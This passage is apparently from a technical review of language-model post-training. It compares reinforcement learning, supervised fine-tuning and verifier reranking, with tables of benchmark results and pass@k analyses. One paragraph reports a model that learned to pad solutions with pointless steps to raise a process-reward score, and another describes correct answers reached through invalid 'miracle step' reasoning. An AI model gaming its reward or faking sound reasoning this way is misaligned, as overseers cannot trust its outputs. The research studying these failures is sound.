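The most similar later study got a different result. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to play ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. A verifier estimated the chance of eventual success after each action. Choudhury used these estimates both as the reward for RL and to pick the best of 16 candidate actions at each turn. The table gives the percentage of 134 unfamiliar games that the model completed.

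| Model | Alone | With verifier, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 64.9 | 67.9 |
| After first round of RL | 73.9 | 84.3 |
| After second round | 85.8 | 88.8 |
| After third round | 88.1 | 91.0 |

The first two rows use a single verifier, as in the DeepMind design. RL alone beat reranking alone, and RL added 16.4 points to the reranked SFT model, about three standard errors. Together the methods gained 19.4 points, compared with 12 points for the sum of their separate gains. With so few games, that difference is only about one standard error, so it is weak evidence that the methods strengthen each other.

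One likely reason for the difference is that the agent had to choose after every action. Uesato and colleagues also tried choosing after every step, and it worked slightly worse than ranking whole solutions. Often every candidate for the next step contained the same mistake, so choosing among them could not avoid it. RL can help in such cases by training the model to generate better candidates.

The results in later rounds look more like those on GSM8K. With reranking, the second round of RL added 4.5 points and the third added 2.2. Choudhury retrained the verifier between rounds, so these gains include any improvement in the verifier. The pattern may depend more on how often a model already succeeds than on whether it has had SFT.

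Gao, Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained several models with RL, using final answers and a modified process reward. On GSM8K, greedy accuracy rose by 18.6 points for a model that started at 50.2%, by 0.8 points for one that started at 86.9%, and not at all for one that started at 95.6%. None of these models used reranking, so even single answers can improve little with RL when a model starts out strong on an easy benchmark.

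### Software agents and the missing comparison

Several recent projects use one judge for both RL and reranking on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software issues. In *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026), a 32-billion-parameter model solved 52.0% of issues after SFT, 55.0% after RL, and 68.2% when the judge also chose among eight attempts. *SWE-Master* (2026), which uses the SWE-World judge for reranking, reports that RL raised its score by a similar amount, from 57.8% to 61.4%.

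The small gains from RL and the large gain from reranking resemble earlier results, but *SWE-World* doesn't report reranking for the SFT model, so we can't tell how much RL adds when reranking is also used. The judge also reads the reference fix and the unit tests, which a developer facing a new issue would not have. The 13-point gain from reranking is therefore an optimistic estimate of the gain in practice.

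*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to evaluate an agent's work without running tests. Using it to choose among 32 attempts raised one model's score from 51.6% to 62.0% and a stronger model's from 67.0% to 74.6%. The paper applies RL to a different model, so its results do not show how the gains from reranking and RL combine.

Most usefully, they compared two early verifiers that were almost equally good at reranking, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training improved steadily with the first as the reward and collapsed with the second. The first was much better at separating successful attempts from failed ones across the whole range of scores, with an AUC higher by 0.095, and its scores matched the true success rates about three times more closely. Venkatkrishna and colleagues had only indirect evidence that a good reranker can be a poor reward, and this experiment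 shows it in training. An experiment with a single verifier may therefore favour reranking simply because that verifier is better suited to it.

### Does a learned reward still beat the answer check?

Later results on this part of the DeepMind study conflict. Gao, Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO on math problems and tested its greedy accuracy on MATH. Rewarding only correct final answers gave 30.58%, and adding an outcome verifier's score gave 30.57%. Adding a process verifier's raw step scores instead cut accuracy to 11.16% after one pass through the data, because the model learned to pad its solutions with pointless steps. When the researchers capped the step scores and rewarded the difference in score between neighbouring steps, accuracy was 31.44%, less than a point above the result from rewarding final answers alone.

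*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) also found a tie. On 60 AIME problems, RL with a learned judge as the reward gained 3.3 points and RL with the answer key gained 3.4. RL with a random reward gained 0.1, so the improvement did not come from the training procedure alone.

Two other studies found that learned rewards helped when combined with unit tests or a rule-based reward. Shum and colleagues reached 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified with unit tests and their judge together, compared with 51.8% with tests alone. The difference is about one standard error, but the combination also scored 1.5 to 2.5 points higher on four other benchmarks. The judge alone did about as well as the tests alone. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) added a process verifier to a rule-based reward and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 89.6% to 94.8%.

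The DeepMind result was stronger than any of these because the verifier outperformed the check without being combined with it. One possible reason is that expert iteration, like reranking, only needs the verifier to find one good solution per problem, whereas PPO and GRPO use every score.

The results on trace error have held up better. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a model trained only on final answers. Many of its solutions contained what they call miracle steps, where the correct result appears suddenly after invalid reasoning. When the model had to answer the problems behind these solutions without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses 83% of the time, compared with 63% for problems where its solutions had other kinds of flaws. They take this as a sign that the model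 had partly memorised the answers.

They then trained with a learned reward that scored the whole solution against a rubric for each problem, and miracle steps became 71% less common. On AIME 2024, the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 samples had both a right answer and sound reasoning rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Comparing only final answers would miss much of this difference.

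## Why reinforcement learning often adds little after strong supervised fine-tuning

On GSM8K, RL helped a fine-tuned model much less than one that had only seen a few worked examples. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Two-Stage Training*, found a similar pattern on harder math. They trained each of three models twice with GRPO and a final-answer check, once directly and once after SFT on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives average greedy accuracy, in percent, on five benchmarks.

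| Model | Start | SFT only | RL only | SFT, then RL | Gain from RL alone | Gain from RL after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.4 | 27.9 | 32.2 | 32.2 | +17.8 | +4.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 20.7 | 18.3 | 21.8 | 18.9 | +1.1 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 26.6 | 37.6 | 42.9 | 45.5 | +16.3 | +7.9 |

Both Qwen models gained far less from RL after SFT than from RL without it. The Llama gains are too small to interpret, since a single AIME problem moves the average by 0.67 points. For Qwen2.5-3B, adding the SFT stage doubled the training time, from 6.1 to 12.3 hours, without changing the final score. The model had learned overlapping things from SFT and RL, so whichever came second added less.

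At least five mechanisms could produce this pattern. Several can operate at once, but they predict different things and call for different remedies.

### Less error is left to remove

A model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points. If RL always removed half of a model's errors, it would add 30 points to a model at 40% and 5 points to a model at 90%, even though it was equally effective on both.

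In these experiments, RL removed a smaller share of the errors when it came after SFT than when it came first. The share fell from 22% to 13% for Qwen3-8B-Base, from 21% to 6% for Qwen2.5-3B, and from 42% to 24% on GSM8K with the outcome verifier as the reward. The ceiling alone would have left this share unchanged, so it explains only part of the shrinking gain. SFT probably also removes the easiest errors first, leaving RL with errors that are harder than average.

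### Sampling already provides part of the gain

RL with a right-or-wrong reward makes correct solutions more likely if the model already finds them some of the time, which raises pass@1 toward pass@k. A reranker relies on the same occasional successes, so a system that already reranks has less to gain from RL.

Suppose RL triples the odds of a correct solution on every problem. The table gives the resulting gain in accuracy, in percentage points, with one sample and when a perfect verifier picks the best of eight.

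| Chance per sample before RL | After RL | Gain, one sample | Gain, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.8% | +3.8 | +22.9 |
| 30% | 56.3% | +26.3 | +5.6 |
| 90% | 96.4% | +6.4 | 0.0 |

On the problem the model solves in 30% of samples, reranking already provides most of the gain RL would have added. On the problem it solves in 2% of samples, RL adds more with reranking than without it, because eight samples rarely include a correct answer before RL and do so much more often afterwards. A reranker therefore makes RL nearly redundant on problems of medium difficulty, but RL could still help on hard ones. Fine-tuning that raises the success rate on many problems from 30% to 90% reduces the gains from both reranking and RL.

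If this explanation is right, a model's pass@k before RL should predict how well RL works. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found this when applying RL to early checkpoints of a language model, and suggests pass@k as a low-compute test of whether RL will help. In the same experiments, RL applied directly to a checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K, while RL after SFT mainly raised pass@1. However, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that RL improved a strong SFT model's pass@k even at large k, so RL after SFT can do more than sharpen the model.

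### Groups whose samples all agree

GRPO learns nothing from a group of samples that are all right or all wrong. As *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) notes, a group of G samples on a problem with success rate p is of this kind with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

With eight samples per group, 6% of groups carry no signal at p = 0.3, 43% at p = 0.9 and 85% at p = 0.98. In the batches of 128 problems that Liu and colleagues used, about 121 groups would carry a signal at p = 0.3, but only about 19 would at p = 0.98. Doubling the group size to 16 helps a little, reducing the share without a signal at p = 0.98 to 72%, but it also doubles the compute needed for sampling.

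Groups with mixed results also provide less training signal as they become more lopsided. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how GRPO's gradient shrinks as the rewards in a group become more uniform. The absolute values of the advantages add up to 8 when four of eight solutions are correct, but 5.3 when seven are.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tests the extreme case by running GRPO only on 190 MATH problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had solved either every time or never in 512 tries. The advantages vanished, so the KL penalty dominated the updates.

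If this explanation is right, harder training problems should bring the gain back, because the model still makes errors that the current training set doesn't expose. This can easily happen when SFT and RL use the same problems, since the model may then solve nearly all of its training problems while still failing on new ones. The remedy is to drop problems that the model always or never solves. For example, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, sampled 16 solutions per problem and kept only problems with between 1 and 15 correct. With filtering, filling a batch with 128 mixed groups takes about 1,100 samples at p = 0.3 and about 6,900 at p = 0.98.

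Rahman and colleagues also measured how much accuracy improves after the training reward stops rising. When trained on eight problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its highest reward after 55 steps, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after 302. By then, their accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 10.8 and 29.7 points, respectively, and neither gained more than 1.5 points afterwards.

### The imitation data may already contain the gains

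If a developer builds an SFT dataset from the best of many sampled solutions, as in expert iteration, the model has in effect been through a round of RL before the RL stage begins. The data can also come from a stronger model that RL has already improved. Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to write solutions to 383,000 prompts, and a model trained to imitate those solutions picks up some of what DeepSeek-R1 learned through RL.

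RL should then add a lot after SFT that teaches only a format, and little after SFT on such a teacher's work. The first half of the prediction holds in *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026). Its SFT stage was meant to teach a 4-billion-parameter model to reason in code, not to improve its accuracy. RL then raised the model's average score from 48.1% to 78.0%. But the original model had scored 62.9% with a suitable prompt, so about half of the 29.9-point gain recovered accuracy lost during SFT. For a 1.7-billion-parameter version, the gain was 24.6 points over the SFT model and 12.5 over the original.

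RL can still improve a model that has already learned by imitating an RL-trained teacher. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) started from models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and RL raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 14.5 points on AIME 2024 and 14.6 on AIME 2025. This may be because the student copies the teacher's style of reasoning better than its accuracy.

### Long fine-tuning can narrow what the model tries

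Each fine-tuning pass over the same solutions makes the model more likely to repeat their exact wording and less likely to produce alternatives. This may be why coverage fell in Cobbe and colleagues' long fine-tuning runs. RL depends on those alternatives because it can only reinforce solutions the model samples. The best-scoring SFT model may therefore be a poor starting point for RL.

*PriFT* (2026) compared several kinds of SFT as preparation for RL. A variant called DFT produced a stronger model than standard SFT did, but the DFT model gained less from RL, especially in pass@16. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) divided a fixed number of passes through the data between SFT and RL. A little SFT followed by a lot of RL gave the best balance of performance on familiar and unfamiliar problems. An RL pass takes more compute than an SFT pass, so the best split may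 be different when total compute is fixed. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), similarly reports that many passes help when SFT is the last stage, but that early SFT checkpoints can be better starting points for RL.

### SFT scores as a guide to scores after RL

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this idea in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-base on solutions written by reasoning models, varying the number of examples and passes and the length of the solutions. They then ran GRPO with a final-answer check at least four times for each recipe, and averaged accuracy over seven math benchmarks.

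In the Llama experiments, the score after SFT explained 43% of the variation in the score after RL (a correlation of about 0.66). Models that scored higher after SFT tended to score higher after RL, but there were many exceptions. In one comparison on MATH-500, a Llama model trained on varied examples started RL 5 points behind a model trained on repeated ones and finished 5.9 points ahead.

Repeating training data caused many of the exceptions. Mistral's SFT score rose for up to four passes over the same data, but its post-RL score stopped improving after two. In most experiments, though, two passes over half of the examples beat one pass over all of them, both before and after RL. SFT scores were also misleading for models trained on the shortest solutions. These solutions were closer to what the models already wrote, so SFT scores rose quickly, but after RL the models scored well below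 those trained on a random selection.

For Qwen3, more SFT data substantially raised the score after SFT but left the final score after RL unchanged, so RL's gain shrank by the same amount. More passes over the same data lowered the final score. SFT on the longest solutions, or on a mix of the longest and shortest, raised it, so the choice of examples mattered more than the amount of data.

Kang and colleagues found two better predictors of scores after RL, the loss on held-out solutions and pass@64. The held-out loss is higher when the model assigns lower probability to reasoning it has not trained on, and it rises when the model overfits. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores after RL.

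| What varied between the SFT models | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

The last two rows have no entries for held-out loss because models trained on different kinds of solutions have no common set on which to compare their losses. The success of pass@64 supports the idea that RL converts pass@k into pass@1, and the success of held-out loss supports the idea that overfitting limits RL.

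Each correlation rests on only 10 to 17 SFT models. Kang and colleagues also left Qwen3 out of these tests because its final scores were so close together. The tests therefore support the predictors only where the choice of SFT clearly affected the outcome.

Liu and colleagues had found instead that, for models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, stronger SFT models stayed ahead after RL, although the gap narrowed considerably. The results may differ partly because Liu and colleagues strengthened SFT mainly by adding new prompts and solutions, whereas many of Kang's counterexamples come from repetition or from selecting short solutions. During RL, Liu and colleagues also adjusted the sampling temperature for each SFT model, aiming for an entropy of about 0.3 to keep the samples varied, while Kang and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 throughout. A better temperature might therefore remove some of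 the harm that Kang and colleagues found from long SFT.

### Two theories of what RL adds

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* why RL should help at all when the data are fixed. Suppose a developer has pairs of responses, with the better one in each pair labeled. The developer can train the generator directly on the pairs, or train a reward model on them and then run RL against it. The second route cannot add information, because the reward model is trained only on the pairs and the generator's new samples have no labels of their own.

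The two methods provably produce the same generator under three assumptions. The reward model and the generator must be able to express the same set of preferences, training must find the exact optimum, and training must not keep the generator close to a reference model. A second version of the proof allows a reference model if the network can represent the ideal generator. In practice RL often performs better, so at least one assumption must fail.

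In experiments on summarising text, Swamy and colleagues found evidence against several simple explanations for why RL helps, such as that it stays closer to the original model. The best-supported explanation is that checking is often easier than generating. Multiplying two numbers to check a factorisation is much easier than finding the factors. A modest dataset may therefore be enough to learn a good verifier but not a good generator, and RL narrows the search to generators that score well under some simple verifier.

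This suggests that RL should add less when there are enough demonstrations for the model to learn to generate solutions directly, and when a solution is as hard to judge as to write. The experiments concern preferences between summaries, so they do not test this argument for math reasoning. The equivalence also does not apply to RL on new problems with known answers, because those answers are information that the SFT data did not contain.

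*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares imitation with verifier-based methods as the limit on solution length increases. The imitation method receives n correct solutions from an expert. The verifier-based method receives n samples from the original model, labelled for correctness. A solution can use up to H tokens and earns one point for each token left when it reaches the correct answer.

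In the worst case, imitation falls short of the best achievable score by at least about H/√n, while a simple method with a verifier falls short by at most about H/n. If n grows in proportion to H, the gap between them grows as √H. This result requires that the original model's solutions to a problem vary a lot in score, and that the model have a reasonable chance of producing one that scores above its own average. The expert must also stay fairly close to the original model, because imitation would otherwise raise other difficulties.

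The gap is small relative to the maximum score. With H and n both at 10,000, and ignoring constants, imitation loses about 100 points out of a possible 10,000, and the verifier method loses about 1. The theorem is therefore more relevant to wasted tokens than to wrong answers. It also does not favour RL over reranking, because both count as verifier-based methods, and one of the paper's main experiments uses best-of-n.

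If strong SFT leaves a model writing nearly the same solution every time, the model violates the theorem's first condition, and the theorem then doesn't guarantee any advantage from a verifier. Setlur and colleagues checked that the pretrained models they used met both conditions and found that imitation did worse when the original model's solutions were more varied.

### When SFT is what makes RL work

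SFT can also increase what RL adds, because a group of samples that all fail provides as little training signal as a group that all succeed. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a small Qwen2 model initially produced a target behaviour in 0.3% of its outputs, and SFT on suitable examples raised this to 8.0%. RL then raised the fine-tuned model's rate above 90%, while the original model never exceeded 7.0% with RL alone. At those starting rates, a group of eight samples would contain both successes and failures 2% of the time for the original model and 49% of the time for the fine-tuned one. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a simplified mathematical setting, where SFT removes an early plateau in RL. In that setting, the best share of compute to spend on RL first rises and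 then falls as the total budget grows.

Rahman and colleagues found that the content of the SFT data matters too. They fine-tuned Llama3.2-3B on 43,500 math problems, using either full reasoning traces or only the final written solutions. They then ran RL under three difficult conditions: only eight training problems, wrong reference answers for 70% of the problems, or a reward for agreeing with the majority. With eight problems or the majority reward, only models that had trained on reasoning traces improved substantially. Models did best in all three conditions when they had also trained beforehand on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

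These results complicate the idea that SFT hurts RL by reducing variety. The Llama models in this study produced more varied solutions than the Qwen models but learned less from RL. On math, the Qwen models' reasoning more often supported their answers, as judged by another language model. Varied solutions helped only if their reasoning was sound. Training traces need not be complete, however. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, cut out the middle of each trace. For one 32-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy after SFT from 73.5% to 75.2%, and they report that trimmed traces also help RL.

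In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) found that the reasoning in the SFT data need not even be correct. They inserted errors into GSM8K solutions in 360 ways, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each version, and then ran GRPO with the true answers. The table gives the share of test problems solved in at least one of two tries.

| SFT data | After SFT | After RL |
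|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.0% |
| Correct solutions | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| Solutions that all contain errors (average) | 13.8% | about 60% |
| Eight short examples with wrong sums | – | 69.3% |

RL added about 17 points after SFT on correct solutions and about 46 after SFT on corrupted ones, and the final scores were nearly the same. A large gain from RL can therefore mean that SFT went badly. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT taught the model the form of a solution and RL taught it to reason. The eight short examples may have worked best because they taught the form without tying the model to particular ways of solving problems.

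They also report a correlation near zero between scores before and after RL. This is weak evidence about SFT in general, because RL brought even the worst corrupted model to within 2 points of the model trained on correct solutions, leaving almost no variation in final scores to predict. The problems were also easy and the model was small. The test accepted only answers in an exact format, which exaggerates the benefit of learning the form. The model without SFT did much better when it had more chances to match the format, solving 80.1% of problems in at least one of 32 tries.

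### Where recent models gained

The gain from RL varies widely across recent training reports. *Gumbel Substitution* (2026) gives scores before and after RL for a model called Teutonic-I, and *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) does the same for Evon. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes several separate RL runs from one starting model, each on a different kind of task.

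| Model and benchmark | Before RL | After RL | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Super, SWE-bench Verified | 73.3 | 72.8 | −0.5 | none |
| Evon, AIME 2026 | 72.1 | 74.6 | +2.5 | 9% |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B, AIME 2024 | 69.7 | 78.6 | +8.9 | 29% |
| Teutonic-I, AIME 2026 | 74.2 | 89.6 | +15.4 | 60% |
| Evon, LiveCodeBench | 51.4 | 61.3 | +9.9 | 20% |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B, AIME 2025 | 50.2 | 67.4 | +17.2 | 35% |
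| Nemotron 3.5 Super, Chartography | 36.0 | 47.3 | +11.3 | 18% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super, AutomationBench | 13.5 | 21.5 | +8.0 | 9% |

The first four rows start within 5 points of each other, but their gains range from 0 to 15 points. A high starting score alone is therefore a poor reason to expect little from RL. Each AIME competition has only 30 problems, so the individual gains are imprecise, but the difference between Evon and Teutonic-I is large.

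The amount of training probably accounts for part of that difference, since the Evon checkpoint comes from only 40 steps of RL. Another part reflects shorter answers more than better reasoning. Before RL, Teutonic-I hit the token limit on 18.8% of its AIME answers, which then counted as wrong. RL cut this to 9.6%, which could account for more than half of the gain. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the share of unfinished answers fell by 7.8 points and the score rose by only 3.3. A longer token limit might have achieved as much without training.

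The largest gains tend to come on tasks where the model must act over many steps. Teutonic-I gained 46.4 points on TMax, where it gets 48 turns per task. The Nemotron run on chart problems gained 11.3 points on Chartography but almost nothing on two other chart benchmarks when the model worked without its tools. Written solutions may prepare a model less well for such tasks, because they cannot show how a program or website will respond to the model's own mistakes. But not every long task shows a gain, and the result on SWE-bench Verified was flat.

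Measuring what RL added in such reports also requires knowing which checkpoint came directly before it. *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, applies preference tuning between SFT and RL for its reasoning model, so the difference between its SFT model and its final model includes the effects of both preference tuning and RL.

### Estimating the gain before paying for it

A developer can rule out some unpromising RL runs before spending much on them, but no measurement taken before training predicts the gain precisely. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) examined 18 further-trained versions of two small models, nearly all trained with RL, on problems that the original models rarely solved. Different runs from the same model improved largely the same problems. Yet measurements available before training, such as the original success rate, explained only 30% and 24% of the predictable variation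 in these gains for the two models. They explained 54% and 58% of the variation in final accuracy, which is easier to predict because a model that starts high usually ends high. The strong correlations that Kang and colleagues found also concern final scores, so they are more useful for choosing a checkpoint than for forecasting its gain.

The following steps put the cheapest measurements first.

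1. **Measure the system as users will see it.** On a few hundred held-out problems, draw at least 64 samples each and compute pass@1, pass@64 and, if the system will rerank, the accuracy of the reranked answer. Count unfinished and badly formatted answers separately, and try to fix those with a longer limit or a better prompt.
2. **Work out the room for improvement.** Suppose pass@1 is 62%, reranked accuracy 74% and pass@64 80%. If RL only made existing successes more reliable, it could add up to 18 points to single answers. The reranked system is only 6 points short of the same level. On multiple-choice questions these figures are too optimistic, because lucky guesses inflate pass@64.
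3. **Check the RL training problems.** Draw eight samples for each and count the groups with both right and wrong answers. If only 15% are mixed, harder problems will probably help more than a longer run.
4. **Choose the SFT checkpoint.** Among models trained on the same data, Kang and colleagues suggest discarding any that have both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another. They then rank the rest by pass@64.
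5. **Look for an earlier RL run from the same original model.** In Duan's tests, the problems on which one existing checkpoint had improved predicted a new run's gains better than any signal from the original model, with correlations of 0.52 against 0.36 for one model and 0.34 against 0.17 for the other.
6. **Run a short pilot.** In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026), most of the gain from RL after strong SFT arrived within 50 steps at a raised learning rate, a tenth of the usual number. If the training reward levels off while held-out accuracy stays flat, Rahman and colleagues advise against spending more on RL. A pilot is less useful for choosing between SFT checkpoints, since the one that improves fastest at first may not finish highest.

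A developer with many SFT candidates can run full RL on three to five of them, then fit a linear model that predicts the final score from pass@64 and held-out loss. When fitted on five Llama models, this approach explained on average 94% of the variation among the other eleven, compared with 57% for a linear model based on pass@1.

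## Testing whether reinforcement learning found anything sampling could not

If RL only makes the model's existing solutions more likely, it overlaps with reranking. But if RL teaches the model to solve new problems, sampling more from the original model cannot replace it. To tell these cases apart, researchers draw many samples per problem from the model before and after RL and compare pass@k as k grows.

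The RL model nearly always leads at k = 1. If the original model overtakes it at larger k, the usual interpretation is that RL made known solutions more likely but lost some rare ones.

Suppose RL raises the success rate from 30% to 60% on half of a benchmark's problems and lowers it from 1% to 0.1% on the other half.

| Samples per problem | Pass@k before RL | Pass@k after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 30.1% |
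| 8 | 51.0% | 50.4% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 61.3% |

RL nearly doubles the accuracy of a single answer, but when each model gets 256 samples per problem, the original model solves far more. A drop in a problem's per-sample success rate from 1% to 0.1% barely changes pass@1, but it cuts the chance of solving that problem at least once in 256 independent samples from about 92% to 23%.

### The result that started the dispute

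In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Their main math comparison used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, each before and after GRPO training with a final-answer check. Both versions of each model got the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens.

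The RL models scored higher at small k on every math benchmark, but the original models overtook them at tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of science and math problems, the original 32B model scored about 9 points higher at k = 128. The original models also already gave reasonable probability to the RL models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL makes sampling more efficient but doesn't add new reasoning, and that imitating a stronger teacher can add it.

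Lucky guesses could explain the crossing, since a model with hundreds of tries can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even 256 random guesses would include the right answer to about 23% of problems. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that a model answered correctly on fewer than 5% of tries. On GSM8K, the original model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one ambiguous case for the original model. Guessing does not seem to explain the crossing, although the AIME sample is tiny.

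The test also cannot separate impossible problems from very hard ones. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Given enough samples, even random tokens would produce a solution. "Unsolvable by the original model" therefore means unsolved within some number of samples.

Pass@k assumes a perfect selector, so a crossing of the pass@k curves does not show that reranking the original model would work better than reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to measure what a model could solve, not how useful it is in practice.

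### Two small follow-ups

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Du, Tang and colleagues looked at 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered incorrectly with greedy decoding before RL but correctly after it. They sampled the original model 64 times on each problem.

| Samples | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@k of the original model | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

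The original model solved all 29 problems within 64 samples, and a perfect selector with eight samples would have recovered more than three quarters of the problems that RL fixed. But GSM8K is easy for this model, which solved these problems on almost a quarter of its tries. The result is weak evidence about problems that the original model solves once in 10,000 tries.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared Qwen3-14B with a version after 200 steps of RL. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The test had 30 problems, so the fall amounts to one problem, from 20 solved to 19, and could easily be chance. The trained version also solved none of the ten problems that the original model never solved. Verma used the result to cancel a longer training run, but calls it decisive only for that setup.

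### How many of the crossings are real

Larger studies have the same difficulty, because pass@k values at neighbouring k come from the same samples. If the RL model happens to do badly on a few hard problems, its curve is lower across large k. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, therefore computed a confidence band for the difference between the two models' curves across all k, and counted a crossing only if the RL model was clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at a larger one.

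Of nine public RL models with token limits of 3,000 to 16,000, only one met this standard, and only narrowly. None did after a correction for testing many models. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine. For all four, the curves visibly crossed between k = 25 and k = 74, but three of the crossings were not statistically supported. Those three may still be real, because the retest used a partly different set of 1,000 problems, and a simulation of one such comparison detected a true loss only about a fifth of the time.

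The token limit can also create or hide a crossing, because an unfinished answer counts as wrong. Yang used the same 1,000 problems to test DeepScaleR-1.5B, an RL model, and the original model it was trained from. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the curves did not cross, and the limit cut off 31% of the original model's answers and 12% of the RL model's. The curves crossed at 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, but the crossing had statistical support only at 32,000. The 8,000-token limit had hidden some of the original model's coverage.

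Yang then tested four RL models on 1,060 new competition problems with the 32,000-token limit. All four had started from models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

| RL model | Lead with 1 sample | Lead with 128 samples | Supported crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes, at 11–61 samples |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes, at 12–63 samples |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | No |
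| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

So some crossings are real, but they are smaller than the early plots suggested, and some models do not cross at all within 128 samples. ProRL lost a little coverage here, even though its developers trained it for unusually long and reported that this expanded what the model could solve.

Anyone repeating the test would do better to add more problems before adding more samples per problem. For one comparison, Yang estimated an 88% chance of detecting the loss with 4,000 problems and 128 samples each, but a 49% chance with 1,000 problems and 512 samples each, which takes the same compute.

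### Where the lost solutions go

Yang found that RL can have opposite effects on equally difficult problems, so a crossing does not simply mean that RL helps on easy problems and hurts on hard ones. The model from which ProRL started solved two AIME 2024 problems on 14 of 128 tries each. ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. On average, RL improved success on hard problems, and the loss at large k came from the 2% to 3% of previously solved problems on which success fell to zero.

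On those problems the RL model kept giving the same wrong answer, often the one that had been the original model's most common mistake. It still failed on most of them when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from. A majority vote would also fail on these problems, however many samples it used.

In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) looked for the point in a solution where variety disappears. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, because a program can list every valid solution. Between steps 50 and 275 of a PPO run on Qwen2.5-3B, pass@1 rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while the share of all valid solutions that appeared in 320 samples fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. Pass@256 fell from 59.6% to 38.5%.

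Most of the change came before the first calculation, in the choice of opening move. The trained model had stopped choosing certain openings, such as "4 ×", but could often still finish from them. It produced a valid solution with such an opening 21.2% of the time when the researchers supplied the opening, compared with 1.8% when it chose freely. Blending some of the later layers with their step-50 weights raised the share of solutions found by 37% without lowering pass@1. The variety that RL removed can therefore be partly recovered, at least in a puzzle with short solutions.

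In the same run, whether RL expanded or shrank coverage depends on the starting point. Before any training, the model rarely wrote a validly formatted answer, and its pass@256 was 22.8%. RL expanded coverage to 38.5% from that baseline, but shrank it by 21 points from step 50, when the model had already learned the format. Zhou and Li used step 50 as the starting point for this reason.

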